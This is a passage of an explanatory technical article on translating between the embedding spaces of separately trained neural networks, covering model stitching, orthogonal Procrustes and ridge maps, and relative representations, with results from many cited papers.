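# Translating between the embedding spaces of different neural networks

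## Why two networks' embeddings do not match

A neural network turns an input, such as a word, sentence or image, into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, often several hundred or several thousand long. This vector is called the input's embedding. Within one network, inputs with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, which is how a search engine can find a document that shares no words with the query. But two networks trained separately assign different vectors to the same sentence, and comparing the numbers directly does not reveal that both vectors represent that sentence.

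Embedding translation converts one network's vectors into another's. Engineers want to use it to join parts of different networks without retraining them. An attacker could use it to read a stolen database of vectors. Since about 2023, researchers have also been trying to let language models exchange vectors instead of written messages.

### Layers, tokens and cosine similarity

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes a network as a chain of functions called layers. A typical layer multiplies its input vector by a grid of numbers called weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result to produce a new vector. Each entry of the new vector is the output of one hidden unit, or neuron. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the last layer's output suits the task. The vectors that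 the intermediate layers produce are the network's hidden states.

A language model also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, and each layer then updates it, so a model with 24 layers computes 24 hidden states per token. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of vector messages between language models, uses "embedding" only for the starting vectors. Most work on translating between embedding spaces uses the word more broadly, including for the single vector that a search model computes for a whole passage.

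The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so chance alone usually gives a cosine near 0. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) point out in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* that rotating, reflecting or rescaling both vectors together leaves the cosine unchanged. Shifting them both by a constant does change it.

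### Three words in two models

Suppose that two models assign two-dimensional embeddings to three words:

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| cat | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| car | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

All six vectors have length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their coordinates. Dog and cat have cosine 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8 in model A and 0 × (−0.6) + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 in model B. Cat and car have cosine 0.6 in both models, and dog and car have 0. Each pair of words is therefore as similar in A as in B. Yet the cosine between A's dog and B's dog is 0, the same as between dog and car within either model. A's vector for car is also identical to B's vector for dog, so a program built on model B that received A's "car" would treat it as "dog", with no sign of an error.

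Model B is model A turned by 90 degrees, so the map (x, y) → (−y, x) translates every word perfectly. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, have terms for the distinction: *similarity* is shared neighbourhood geometry, and *alignment* is shared coordinates. A and B are perfectly similar and not aligned at all. (Other authors are looser with the word "alignment".)

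Real models come fairly close to this picture. Moschella and colleagues compared two older sets of word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, on about 20,000 shared English words and found an average cosine of 0.01 between a word's two vectors. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model with hidden states of 512 numbers, that differ only in their random seed. McCann computed the orthogonal map (a rotation or reflection) that best carries one copy's hidden states onto another's, and measured how far that map is from the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. The average distance was 31.99, compared with 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions.

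The fitting procedure returns an orthogonal map whatever the data look like, so finding one proves little. Better evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to break hidden states into features and rebuild them, which McCann trained on one copy. On the deeper layers of another copy, it did worse than a constant guess before the rotation and recovered 85 to 99% of the variance after it. Even after the rotation, though, the activity of individual features on the same text matched only loosely across copies, with average correlations between 0.25 and 0.44. Pythia-70m is also tiny by current standards, and McCann leaves testing on models above ten billion parameters to future work.

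### Where the mismatch comes from

*PolyPythias* (2025) added nine new seeds at each of five Pythia model sizes. It reports that the seed in these runs controls both the initial weights and the order of the training data.

Initial weights matter because a network can carry out the same computation in a huge number of equivalent ways, and the starting point influences which one training reaches. Swapping the third and seventh units of a hidden layer, together with the weights into and out of each, swaps two entries of the hidden state. The next layer still receives the same sums, so the output is the same for every input. In the notation of *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a two-layer network W₂σ(W₁x) equals (W₂P⁻¹)σ(PW₁x) for any reordering P of the hidden units, because σ acts on each unit separately and in the same way. Even a layer of ten units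 has 3,628,800 orderings.

Transformers, the design behind most current language models, also have a continuous freedom. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, restates a theorem for transformers that use a common normalisation step called RMSNorm: rotating every weight matrix that touches the residual stream in a coordinated way leaves the model's function exactly the same. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) combines the two freedoms, reordering the units of the feed-forward layers and rotating the stream. So for any such transformer, one could build another with identical outputs and hidden states rotated by any angle. The theorem does not show that separately trained transformers are related in this way, but McCann's measurements suggest that small ones approximately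 are.

Data order can separate two training runs even when they start from the same weights. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from the same starting weights, varying only the order and random distortion of the images. They then blended each pair's final weights, expecting every blend to have a low error if the two runs had stayed together. When the runs separated at the start of training, only the smallest network met this test. ResNet-20 runs had to share the first 3% of training to meet it, and runs of the larger ResNet-50 had to share the first 20%. The experiment concerns weights, and embeddings only indirectly, but it shows that a common starting point does not guarantee common coordinates.

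Models of different designs can also differ in the size of their vectors and in how they split text into tokens. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares embedding models including CLIP, whose vectors have 512 entries, GTR, whose vectors have 768, and Qwen, whose vectors have 2,560. The cosine of two vectors with different numbers of entries is undefined. If one tokenizer keeps "unhelpful" whole and another cuts it into three pieces, one model has a single hidden state for the word and the other has three, so someone has to decide how to pair them. Search models that compress a passage into one vector avoid this second problem.

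### Shared ancestry and model families

Two models have shared ancestry if they descend from the same initial or pretrained weights. A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one design, usually with one tokenizer. Shared ancestry and family membership are easy to confuse because they often coincide, as in two customised versions of the same Llama model.

Models in the same family can start from different weights. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M share a developer, a design and a tokenizer, but each began from its own random weights, and their hidden states differ in length. Conversely, different groups released the embedding models E5, GTE and Stella, but all three have the same backbone, the pretrained network that was trained further to produce them. That backbone is BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018.

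Jha and colleagues compared different models' vectors for the same text before any translation. The average cosine was between −0.03 and 0.04 for models with different backbones, and between 0.38 and 0.68 among the three BERT descendants. When they compared each vector with 8,192 candidates from the other model, the nearest candidate was the correct one at least 99% of the time among the BERT descendants, and practically never for the other pairs. A method that finds the correct GTE vector for an E5 vector therefore achieves very little, because the untranslated vectors can be matched about as well.

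Networks with shared ancestry can still need translation. McCann also compared an early and a late snapshot of a single Pythia-70m run. The map between them was about half as far from the identity map as the map between different seeds (16.8 against 32). Even so, the sparse autoencoder from one snapshot failed on the other until McCann applied the rotation.

### Closeness, retrieval and function

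There are three common ways to check a translation, and papers that report success do not all mean the same one.

The closeness test averages the cosine between each translated vector and the target network's own vector for the same input. It is the easiest test to pass and to misread. Jha and colleagues include a baseline that assigns each vector of one model to some vector of the other. From the Granite model to GTE, its average cosine was 0.85, but it almost never found the right text. Presumably GTE's vectors for unrelated texts already lie close together, so even a wrong answer scores well. Jha and colleagues' own translator scored only slightly higher, at 0.87, but found the right text 95% of the time.

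The retrieval test measures top-1 accuracy, the proportion of translated vectors whose nearest neighbour in the target space is the correct one. The difficulty of the test depends on the number and kind of candidates. Mean rank is the average position of the correct vector among the candidates. A perfect mean rank is 1, and chance is about 4,096 for 8,192 candidates.

The function test feeds the translated vector to the receiving network and observes what the network does. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) asked, "can network B achieve its task using the representations of network A?" They found that a translation fitted only to match the vectors closely could still ruin the receiving network's accuracy at some layers.

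In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) fitted a linear map from the hidden states of Pythia-160M to those of Pythia-410M and reached a cosine of about 0.97. When they replaced the larger model's hidden states with the translated ones while it answered questions, its rate of correct answers fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. Part of the problem was vector length, which cosine does not measure. The translated vectors had an average length of 0.85, compared with 68.7 for the larger model's own. But rescaling them raised the rate only to 0.8%, while inserting the larger model's own states by the same procedure left the rate at 8.8%. The experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from the transfer, because the larger model was already poor at the task and had the full question, but the drop in correct answers is still informative. *Portable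 Semantics, Private Dialects* (2026) cites a study by Cardenas Piepereit in which transfer worked for only one of three pairs of language models, although all three pairs looked comparably well matched.

Ordering the tests from weak to strong is only a rule of thumb. Untranslated E5 and Stella vectors have a cosine of just 0.38 but still pass the retrieval test almost perfectly. Balogh and Jelasity (2024) showed in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* that a link trained directly on the receiver's task can produce vectors that yield the right answers but are quite unlike the receiver's own. Passing the function test therefore shows that the link works, but not necessarily that the two networks represent things alike.

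### What a translator has to work with

The difficulty of translation depends heavily on what models and data are available. It is easiest when one can run both models, because one can then encode the same texts with each and collect as much paired data as one likes. Collecting hidden states also requires access to a model's internals, which in practice means using open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

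Sometimes only a few pairs are available. In the three-word example, one pair is not enough. The rotation (x, y) → (−y, x) carries A's dog to B's dog, but so does the reflection (x, y) → (y, x), which would put cat and car in the wrong places. Adding the pair for car rules out the reflection. By the same reasoning, an orthogonal map in 768 dimensions needs about 768 independent pairs to determine it completely. With fewer pairs, one can instead use the known inputs as anchors, which every model encodes, and describe every other input by its similarities to them. This description is called a relative representation. With dog and car as anchors, the relative representation of cat is (0.8, 0.6) in both models. Moschella and colleagues used 300 anchor words for FastText and Word2Vec.

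In the hardest case, there are two sets of vectors and no known pairs between them. Jha and colleagues consider an attacker who has stolen a database of embeddings, cannot query the model that produced them, and knows only, for example, that the hidden documents are in English. The attacker can encode other English texts with a different model. The toy example can be solved without pairs because, in both sets, only "cat" has a cosine of 0.8 with one neighbour and 0.6 with the other. If all three cosines were equal, the words would be indistinguishable. Real sets contain different texts, so no vector has an exact counterpart, and only the overall shapes of the two sets can guide the match. This requires separately trained models to produce similar shapes, which is disputed.

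### Vectors as messages

Language models currently pass information to each other as text, which the sender has to generate token by token and the receiver has to process again. Liu estimates that one token can convey at most 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. This comparison overstates the advantage of vectors, because a message has many tokens and raw capacity is not the same as usable information, but sending vectors can still save computation.

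Most of the field has so far avoided the translation problem. Of the eighteen core works in Liu's survey, twelve assume the same model at both ends, and only two deal with models of different architectures. Liu still recommends text for messages between organisations. Newer work is more ambitious. *J-Comm* (2026) designs its link for senders and receivers whose hidden states differ in length, and extends it to different vocabularies. *LatBridge* (2026) argues that earlier methods do not establish whether a link remains usable after developers replace one of the models, which they do often.

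If two companies wanted their models to exchange vectors, the models would not derive from a common model and would probably use different tokenizers, and the companies would have little reason to show each other their models' internals. Could vectors replace text between such models, or does the exchange work only between closely related models?

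## Model stitching: joining the front of one network to the back of another

Model stitching is the simplest form of the function test. It connects the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another through a small trainable layer that translates between them. When the combined network worked, some researchers concluded that the two original networks represent their inputs in similar ways. Since about 2022, others have shown why this does not follow.

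### The procedure

Take two trained networks, A (the sender) and B (the receiver), and freeze them, so that further training cannot change their weights. Cut A after layer l and B after layer m. Write A₁ for A's layers up to l, B₁ for B's layers up to m, and B₂ for the rest of B. The intact receiver computes B(x) = B₂(B₁(x)). The stitched network drops B₁ and computes

h(x) = B₂(s(A₁(x)))

where s is the stitching layer, the only part that one trains. In the three-word example, s would be the map (x, y) → (−y, x).

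Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, score the result by its stitching penalty:

penalty = error of h − error of B

If B alone misclassifies 7% of test images and h misclassifies 9%, the penalty is two percentage points. A penalty of zero means A's early layers work as well with the back of B as B's own early layers do, and a negative penalty means they work better.

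*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) lists different targets for training s. Task-loss training adjusts s until h(x) gives the correct label. A variant uses B's outputs, including its mistakes, as the target. Direct matching ignores the outputs and minimises ‖s(A₁(x)) − B₁(x)‖, the distance between the translated hidden state and the one B computes for the same input. For a linear s, this is a least-squares problem with a closed-form solution, which Balogh and Jelasity compute from 100 images.

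Task-loss training accepts any vector from which B₂ produces the right answer. Direct matching penalises every deviation from B's own hidden state, including deviations that make no difference to B₂. Athanasiadis and colleagues consider task-loss training potentially too forgiving and direct matching too strict.

### Why the inserted layer has to be weak

A low penalty would reveal little about A if s were itself a deep network, because s could then learn to turn almost any hidden states into any others. Bansal and colleagues demonstrated a version of this problem by freezing the first layers of a randomly initialized ResNet-164, a 164-layer image classifier, and training all the later ones. The resulting accuracy was not always enough to tell the random network from a trained one.

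The usual choice for the stitching layer s is therefore a linear map plus a constant. In a convolutional image network, the hidden state is a grid of positions with a vector at each, and s is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same map at every position and cannot move information between positions. In a transformer, s applies the same map to every token. Such a layer can merge into an adjacent layer, so the stitched network is no more complex than the originals.

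Even a linear map can learn something, so a careful experiment includes a control with an untrained sender. In Bansal and colleagues' control, the penalty was high at deep layers but low at the first few, presumably because a linear map can largely undo one or two random layers. A low penalty close to the input is therefore weak evidence that the two networks represent data similarly. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes using the same control to gauge how much unwanted learning the stitch does.

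### Early results on image classifiers

Stitching began with Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. Their receiver was AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They replaced its first layers with those of three networks of similar but not identical structure. One had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which AlexNet had also trained, one from Places, a collection of scenes, and one from a mixture of the two. They trained the stitch on ImageNet labels. AlexNet alone has an error of 43%, and the stitched networks had these errors:

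| Stitched after | ImageNet sender | Places sender | Mixed sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| Layer 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Without a stitching layer, the error was above 99%. With one, the first two layers were nearly interchangeable regardless of what the network supplying them had been trained on, but using the fifth layer of the Places network raised the error by 22 percentage points. Lenc and Vedaldi took this to mean that early layers compute generic descriptions of an image and later ones specialise.

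Bansal and colleagues tested a stronger idea they called the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations. They mostly stitched pairs of networks with the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the architectures included ResNet-18 at three widths, ResNet-164, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. On ImageNet they used ResNet-50. They could stitch two copies trained from different random seeds at every layer with penalties of at most about 3 points. They could also stitch self-supervised networks, which learn features from unlabelled images, into supervised ones with penalties of up to 5 points.

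Bansal and colleagues found that a network's early layers can work well in another network even when they were trained on coarse or partly wrong labels. They trained some networks only to tell animals from objects, and others with 10% or 50% of the labels randomised. The first half of these networks' layers worked about as well in a standard ten-class network as that network's own early layers. Only layers trained on entirely random labels failed this test. Early layers from better networks also improved weaker ones. For example, layers trained on 25,000 images lowered the error of a network trained on 10,000.

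Some of these results disagree with those from CKA, a score for how far two networks agree on all pairwise similarities among inputs. Between a supervised and a self-supervised ResNet-18, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images, CKA fell as low as 0, although the better network's layers improved the weaker one. Bansal and colleagues explain the difference with a thought experiment. Appending 1,000 random numbers to every hidden state lowers CKA, but a stitching layer can multiply them by zero. They count this as an advantage of stitching, since nothing useful about the representation has changed. But because stitching can discard whatever the task does not need, it may also hide real differences between networks.

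### Stitching late layers into early ones

Bansal and colleagues had joined only corresponding layers, such as the fourth block of one network to the fifth of another. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets of 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10, each to above 90% accuracy, and stitched every block of each network into every block of every other, resizing the grids where necessary. They expected high accuracy only where the two blocks were at about the same depth.

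Instead, accuracy was high whenever the sender's block was at the same relative depth as the receiver's or deeper, however far apart the two were. The output of a late block could replace that of a very early one, and the receiver would process it through all its remaining layers and still classify the image correctly. Stitching from an early block to a late one worked poorly. Senders with random weights mostly failed, so the stitching layers were not powerful enough to produce the high accuracy by themselves.

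Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. Late layers may retain more detail about the image than people assume, so that a linear map can recover what an early layer would have computed. Or the stitch may produce vectors that are unlike the receiver's own but still lead to the right label. They favoured the second explanation and tested it by measuring whether the stitched vectors lay farther from the receiver's own than those from a stitch trained by direct matching. They usually did, but the difference was too small to decide between the two explanations.

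Balogh and Jelasity supplied better evidence by training a detector for each layer of each receiver to separate the layer's normal hidden states from abnormal ones. After task-loss training, the detector could usually tell the translated vectors from the receiver's own almost perfectly, although the stitched networks were usually excellent classifiers. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself, because training started from the identity map, which was already a perfect solution, and moved the map away from it.

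They also tested whether each layer in a network scored as most similar to itself, as it should under any measure of similarity. Stitching by task loss passed this test for 64% of layers in ResNet-18 and 24% in a small vision transformer, while direct matching passed for all layers in both. Some of the failures may be near-ties, since many layer pairs scored close to the maximum, but a score that cannot distinguish a layer from distant layers is little use for comparing networks.

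### Colours, birdsong and noise

In these experiments, both networks had learned to classify the same kind of picture. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that relied on different features. They started with images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where each digit always had its own colour. One network had learned to classify these images by colour and ignore the digit, and another to classify them by digit and ignore the colour. The colour network could be stitched into the digit network at every point they tried, and the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

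The colour network might still pass on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour. They gave each colour a digit as its label and stitched the sender into a receiver that had learned only from grey digits. The stitched network scored 100% at every layer, compared with the receiver's 99.0% on its own task.

They then replaced the sender's output with synthetic data. They drew a random vector for each class, made thousands of noisy copies of it, and passed these through a stitching layer into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was under 5% when they stitched before the first or second block, 97% before the third, and 100% from the fourth onwards, compared with the receiver's 76% on real photographs. They also stitched an ImageNet network into one that recognised birds from spectrograms of their songs, after pairing each of ten kinds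 of picture with a bird species. The stitched network reached 88% at the last layer, ten points above the birdsong network's score on its own task.

Linear algebra shows how this is possible. Suppose the sender's hidden states form K tight clusters, one per class, with centres c₁ to c_K. If the centres are linearly independent, which is practically certain for ten random vectors with hundreds of entries, then for any targets t₁ to t_K there is a matrix S with Sc_k = t_k for every k. If each t_k is a hidden state that B₂ assigns to class k, the stitched network will classify almost perfectly. The matrix only has to match up ten labels, however the clusters arose. Smith and colleagues showed this by stitching a digit classifier to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8, which worked well at the later layers. Making the noise clusters more diffuse lowered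 the accuracy, as the explanation predicts.

Clustering also explains the pattern that Hernandez and colleagues found. A classifier's late layers group images by class, so a linear map can send each class to a suitable region of the receiving layer's space, even if that layer is an early one. Early layers have not yet separated the classes, and a linear map from an early layer to a late one cannot replace the layers in between.

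Some pairs of networks stitch together poorly. When Smith and colleagues stitched a network trained on ImageNet pictures with altered textures into the standard ImageNet network, it reached at most 49% accuracy, far below the standard network's 76%. The tasks in these experiments were also coarse, and in the colour, noise and birdsong experiments the stitch learned an arbitrary pairing from labels. The results show that a low penalty does not guarantee shared information, but they do not show how often a low penalty is misleading when both networks have learned the same demanding task.

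### What a low penalty proves

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, state the valid inference exactly. Let Z_A and Z_B be the two networks' hidden states and Y the correct answer. If the back of B makes the best possible use of Z_B, and s can be any function, then a penalty of zero is possible exactly when

I(Z_B; Y | Z_A) = 0

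which means that for someone who already knows Z_A, Z_B adds no information about Y. When s has to be linear, the result holds relative to what linear maps can extract. It also runs in one direction only, since Z_A may contain much that Z_B lacks. Almudévar and Ortega therefore require a successful stitch each way before they call two representations functionally similar, and they take the worse of the two scores.

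They also prove that similarity on a detailed task implies similarity on any coarser task derived from it. For example, networks that are interchangeable for naming dog breeds are also interchangeable for telling dogs from cats, but the reverse isn't always true. The most detailed task is reconstructing the input, and only success at it would show that both hidden states contain the same information.

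A low penalty shows that, for this task and inputs like these, A's hidden states contain the information the back of B needs, and that a map as simple as s can deliver it. It does not show that the two networks rely on the same properties of the input, that s reproduces B's own hidden states, or that the combined network would work on a task requiring finer distinctions. These limits may not matter to an engineer who only needs the combined network to work.

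A high penalty is also ambiguous. Balogh and Jelasity argue that failure even with task-loss training is good evidence that the networks are incompatible. Smith and colleagues reply that training may have missed a map that exists, and later results on large image models support their view.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tried to repair the method. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until A's hidden state at the stitch is almost the same as for the real image. The result may not look like the original to a person, but A's later layers receive almost the same input. They train the stitch to reproduce B's own response to these synthetic images, then test it on real ones. If A's hidden state leaves out something B depends on, B will respond differently to the synthetic image than to the real one, and the stitch will learn the wrong response for the real image.

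Athanasiadis and colleagues tested the repaired version of stitching on a sender that had learned to classify images by a single coloured pixel planted in each one. Ordinary stitching rated the sender as highly similar to a normal classifier at deep layers, while the repaired version scored it at chance. Without the repair, direct matching, which Balogh and Jelasity recommend, also wrongly rated the two networks as similar. The experiments cover only image classifiers, and Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of similarity for judging the new score.

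### Large image models from different developers

Most of this work used small networks trained on the same data. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied large general-purpose models in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, chiefly Meta's DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and Google's SigLIP 2, which learned from images with text. Both have 24 layers, but they share no weights or training data. The stitching layer was a small two-layer network, somewhat more flexible than a linear map, and the task was to classify satellite images.

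Earlier training methods worked poorly when the cut was near the input. With DINOv2 as the sender and a cut after layer 2, task-loss training reached only 25% accuracy. Direct matching made the vectors at the cut almost identical, but the small remaining differences grew as they passed through the frozen layers. Mai and colleagues instead trained the stitch to reproduce the receiver's final features first, then trained it on the labels. This raised accuracy to 52% at layer 2 and 72% at layer 18. Since the networks and the cut at layer 2 were the same, the earlier failure there was caused by the training method rather than by incompatibility between the networks.

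Some of the accuracy could come from the stitching layer, because it learns the new task. To control for this, Mai and colleagues inserted an identical layer into each model on its own. The combined models beat these controls at every position, so stitching apparently gives the receiving model information it lacked. This is good evidence that models from different developers can exchange hidden states, at least for image classification, which doesn't involve mismatched tokenizers.

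### Language models

To predict the next token, a language model has to spread probability over tens of thousands of tokens rather than choose among ten classes, so a stitch that only matches up a few clusters will perform poorly. A successful stitch between language models would therefore be stronger evidence that their representations are similar, but the results so far are weaker than those for classifiers.

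Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined smaller and larger models of the same family. They fitted linear maps in both directions by direct matching, with an added term that rewards the two maps for undoing each other. The scores are prediction losses on web text, where lower is better:

| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small front, large back | Large front, small back |
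|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the intact models. That description fits the small GPT-2 front on the medium back, but none of the six combinations predicted text better than the small model alone. For the Gemma pair with the small front, the loss corresponds to about 2.5 times the per-token uncertainty of the intact 9B model. A better front also didn't help a weaker back, whereas it did in Bansal and colleagues' image classifiers. Training on the prediction task itself might have narrowed the gap.

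*Investigating Representation Universality* (2024) trains linear stitches on next-token prediction, joining models within the Pythia family and within the OPT family. One stitched Pythia model wrote a fluent sentence about functional MRI, a brain-scanning method, but described it as a way to make images of the heart. When the two models use different tokenizers, the paper sets the target to the first token that the receiver's tokenizer would cut from the remaining text. This defines what the stitched model should predict, but the receiver's layers still get one vector for each of the sender's tokens, and they were never trained on text divided that way.

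Engineers who mainly want a usable model often train more than the stitch. *KLAS* (2026) joins the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 at layers whose next-token predictions already agree, then fine-tunes the result for ten epochs. It scores better than a rival method, which shows that the choice of layers matters but is little evidence of whether the original parts were compatible.

*NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to joining language models from different developers. It connects Pythia-6.9B, a transformer, to RWKV-4 7B, a recurrent model with a fixed-size memory. Both had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, and their weights stayed frozen. A single trained adapter translates between them at any layer, in either direction. The combined models answered multiple-choice questions, and the ones tested on writing text produced well-formed sentences.

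However, none of the combinations matched Pythia's accuracy, and only one was significantly better than RWKV alone, on a single set of science questions. Predictions became much worse on Wikipedia articles, a kind of text the adapter was not trained on. The most useful combination put 5 layers of Pythia in front of 27 layers of RWKV. It needed 84% less attention memory than Pythia and was about as accurate as RWKV. This is a modest result, because the combination is mostly RWKV, and RWKV alone needs no attention memory.

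Kotama and colleagues had also chosen an easy pair of models. Both have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, were originally trained on the same text collection, and use the same tokenizer, so every hidden state in one has an obvious counterpart in the other.

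## Translating with paired examples: fitted maps and relative representations

Direct matching is one of the two main ways to train a stitching layer, and it doesn't use the receiving network's task. It needs only paired data, so it also works for models that return just a final embedding, as commercial search models usually do. One can fit a map from one space to the other if there are enough pairs, or use the paired inputs as anchors for relative representations. Both methods take little compute, and both require that roughly the same inputs be similar in the two models' embedding spaces.

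### Ridge regression and the Procrustes problem

Suppose that models A and B have encoded the same n inputs. Write A's vectors as the rows of a matrix X and B's as the rows of Y, so that row i of each belongs to input i. A linear map is a matrix W, and its error on the pairs is ‖XW − Y‖², the sum of the squared entries of the difference. Ordinary least squares picks the W with the smallest error. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large entries in W:

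minimise ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

The solution is W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters most when pairs are scarce. With fewer independent pairs than A's vectors have entries, infinitely many matrices fit the pairs perfectly, and most of them translate new inputs badly. People usually choose λ by testing several values on held-out pairs. *Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation* (2026), which fits maps between releases of an embedding model for satellite data, tries eight values from 0.000001 to 1,000.

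The orthogonal Procrustes problem allows only rotations and reflections:

minimise ‖XW − Y‖² subject to WᵀW = I

Peter Schönemann published the solution in 1966. An orthogonal W leaves lengths unchanged, so after expanding the square, the only term that still depends on W is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of WᵀXᵀY, which should be as large as possible. Singular value decomposition factors XᵀY into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers. The trace then equals that of ZΣ, with Z = VᵀWᵀU. Z is itself orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when Z is the identity. That gives

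W = UVᵀ

In the three-word example, with dog and car as the pairs, XᵀY has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). This matrix is already a rotation, so W is equal to it. W maps A's vector for cat, (0.8, 0.6), to (−0.6, 0.8), which is B's vector for cat.

A ridge map can rotate the space, stretch some directions and flatten others. An orthogonal map can only rotate or flip it, so it preserves every similarity in the source model, including those that differ in the target model. Both maps send the zero vector to itself and so cannot correct a constant shift, which is why one first subtracts each set's average vector from its embeddings. Neither map can bend the space, which requires a nonlinear map such as a small neural network.

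Ridge regression works even when the two spaces have different dimensions, since W can be rectangular. For an orthogonal map, one can add zeros to the vectors with fewer entries, which preserves their norms and the angles between them. When translating from 512 entries to 768, the translated vectors then occupy only a 512-dimensional subspace of the target space. In the other direction, any part of a vector outside the smaller space is lost.

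### How far a rotation goes

Since a rotation cannot change similarities, it works only if the two models already agree on them. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, proved how much agreement is enough. For every two inputs, compare the dot product of their vectors in one model with that in the other, and let δ² be the average squared difference. After the best orthogonal map, the average squared distance between an input's translated vector and its true one is at most

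√(2D) · δ

where D is the number of entries. For vectors of length 1 with 768 entries, √(2D) is about 39. To guarantee an average squared distance of 0.5, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.75, the two models' cosines would have to agree to within about 0.013. That is a lot to ask of two separately trained models. But the formula describes the worst case, and for all 21 pairs of text models that Maystre and colleagues measured, the actual distance was well below it.

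They also tested the maps in search, using seven text models of different sizes and ages. One model encoded the documents and another encoded the queries, and they fitted each map on 10,000 documents encoded by both. Search across models failed almost completely without translation but became usable with an orthogonal map. On two of three benchmarks, using a stronger model for the queries could give much better results than using the document model alone.

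A least-squares map always fits the training pairs at least as well as a rotation, because every rotation is also a linear map. But it gave worse search results, especially when the query model was the stronger of the two, though it sometimes did better when the query model was weaker. Maystre and colleagues suggest that a rotation preserves distinctions found only in the stronger model's embeddings, while least squares loses some of them to fit the weaker model's embeddings more closely. Results stopped improving at about 10,000 pairs, although about 768 would determine an exact rotation. The extra pairs presumably help because real models' embeddings are not exact rotations of each other, and more pairs average out the differences.

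### Relative representations

Relative representations need no fitting. Moschella and colleagues choose k anchors, have each model encode them, and replace every vector x with its cosines to that model's own anchor vectors:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a_k))

The result has k entries however long the model's own vectors are, so unequal dimensions do not matter.

To see which differences between models this removes, suppose that B's vectors are A's after a rotation Q and a rescaling by s. Then

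cos(sQx, sQa) = s²(Qx · Qa) / (s‖Qx‖ · s‖Qa‖) = (x · a) / (‖x‖‖a‖) = cos(x, a)

The factors of s cancel, and the rotation preserves dot products and lengths, so cat becomes (0.8, 0.6) in both models of the three-word example when dog and car are the anchors.

A shift does not cancel. If every vector moves by b, the dot product becomes

(x + b) · (a + b) = x · a + x · b + a · b + b · b

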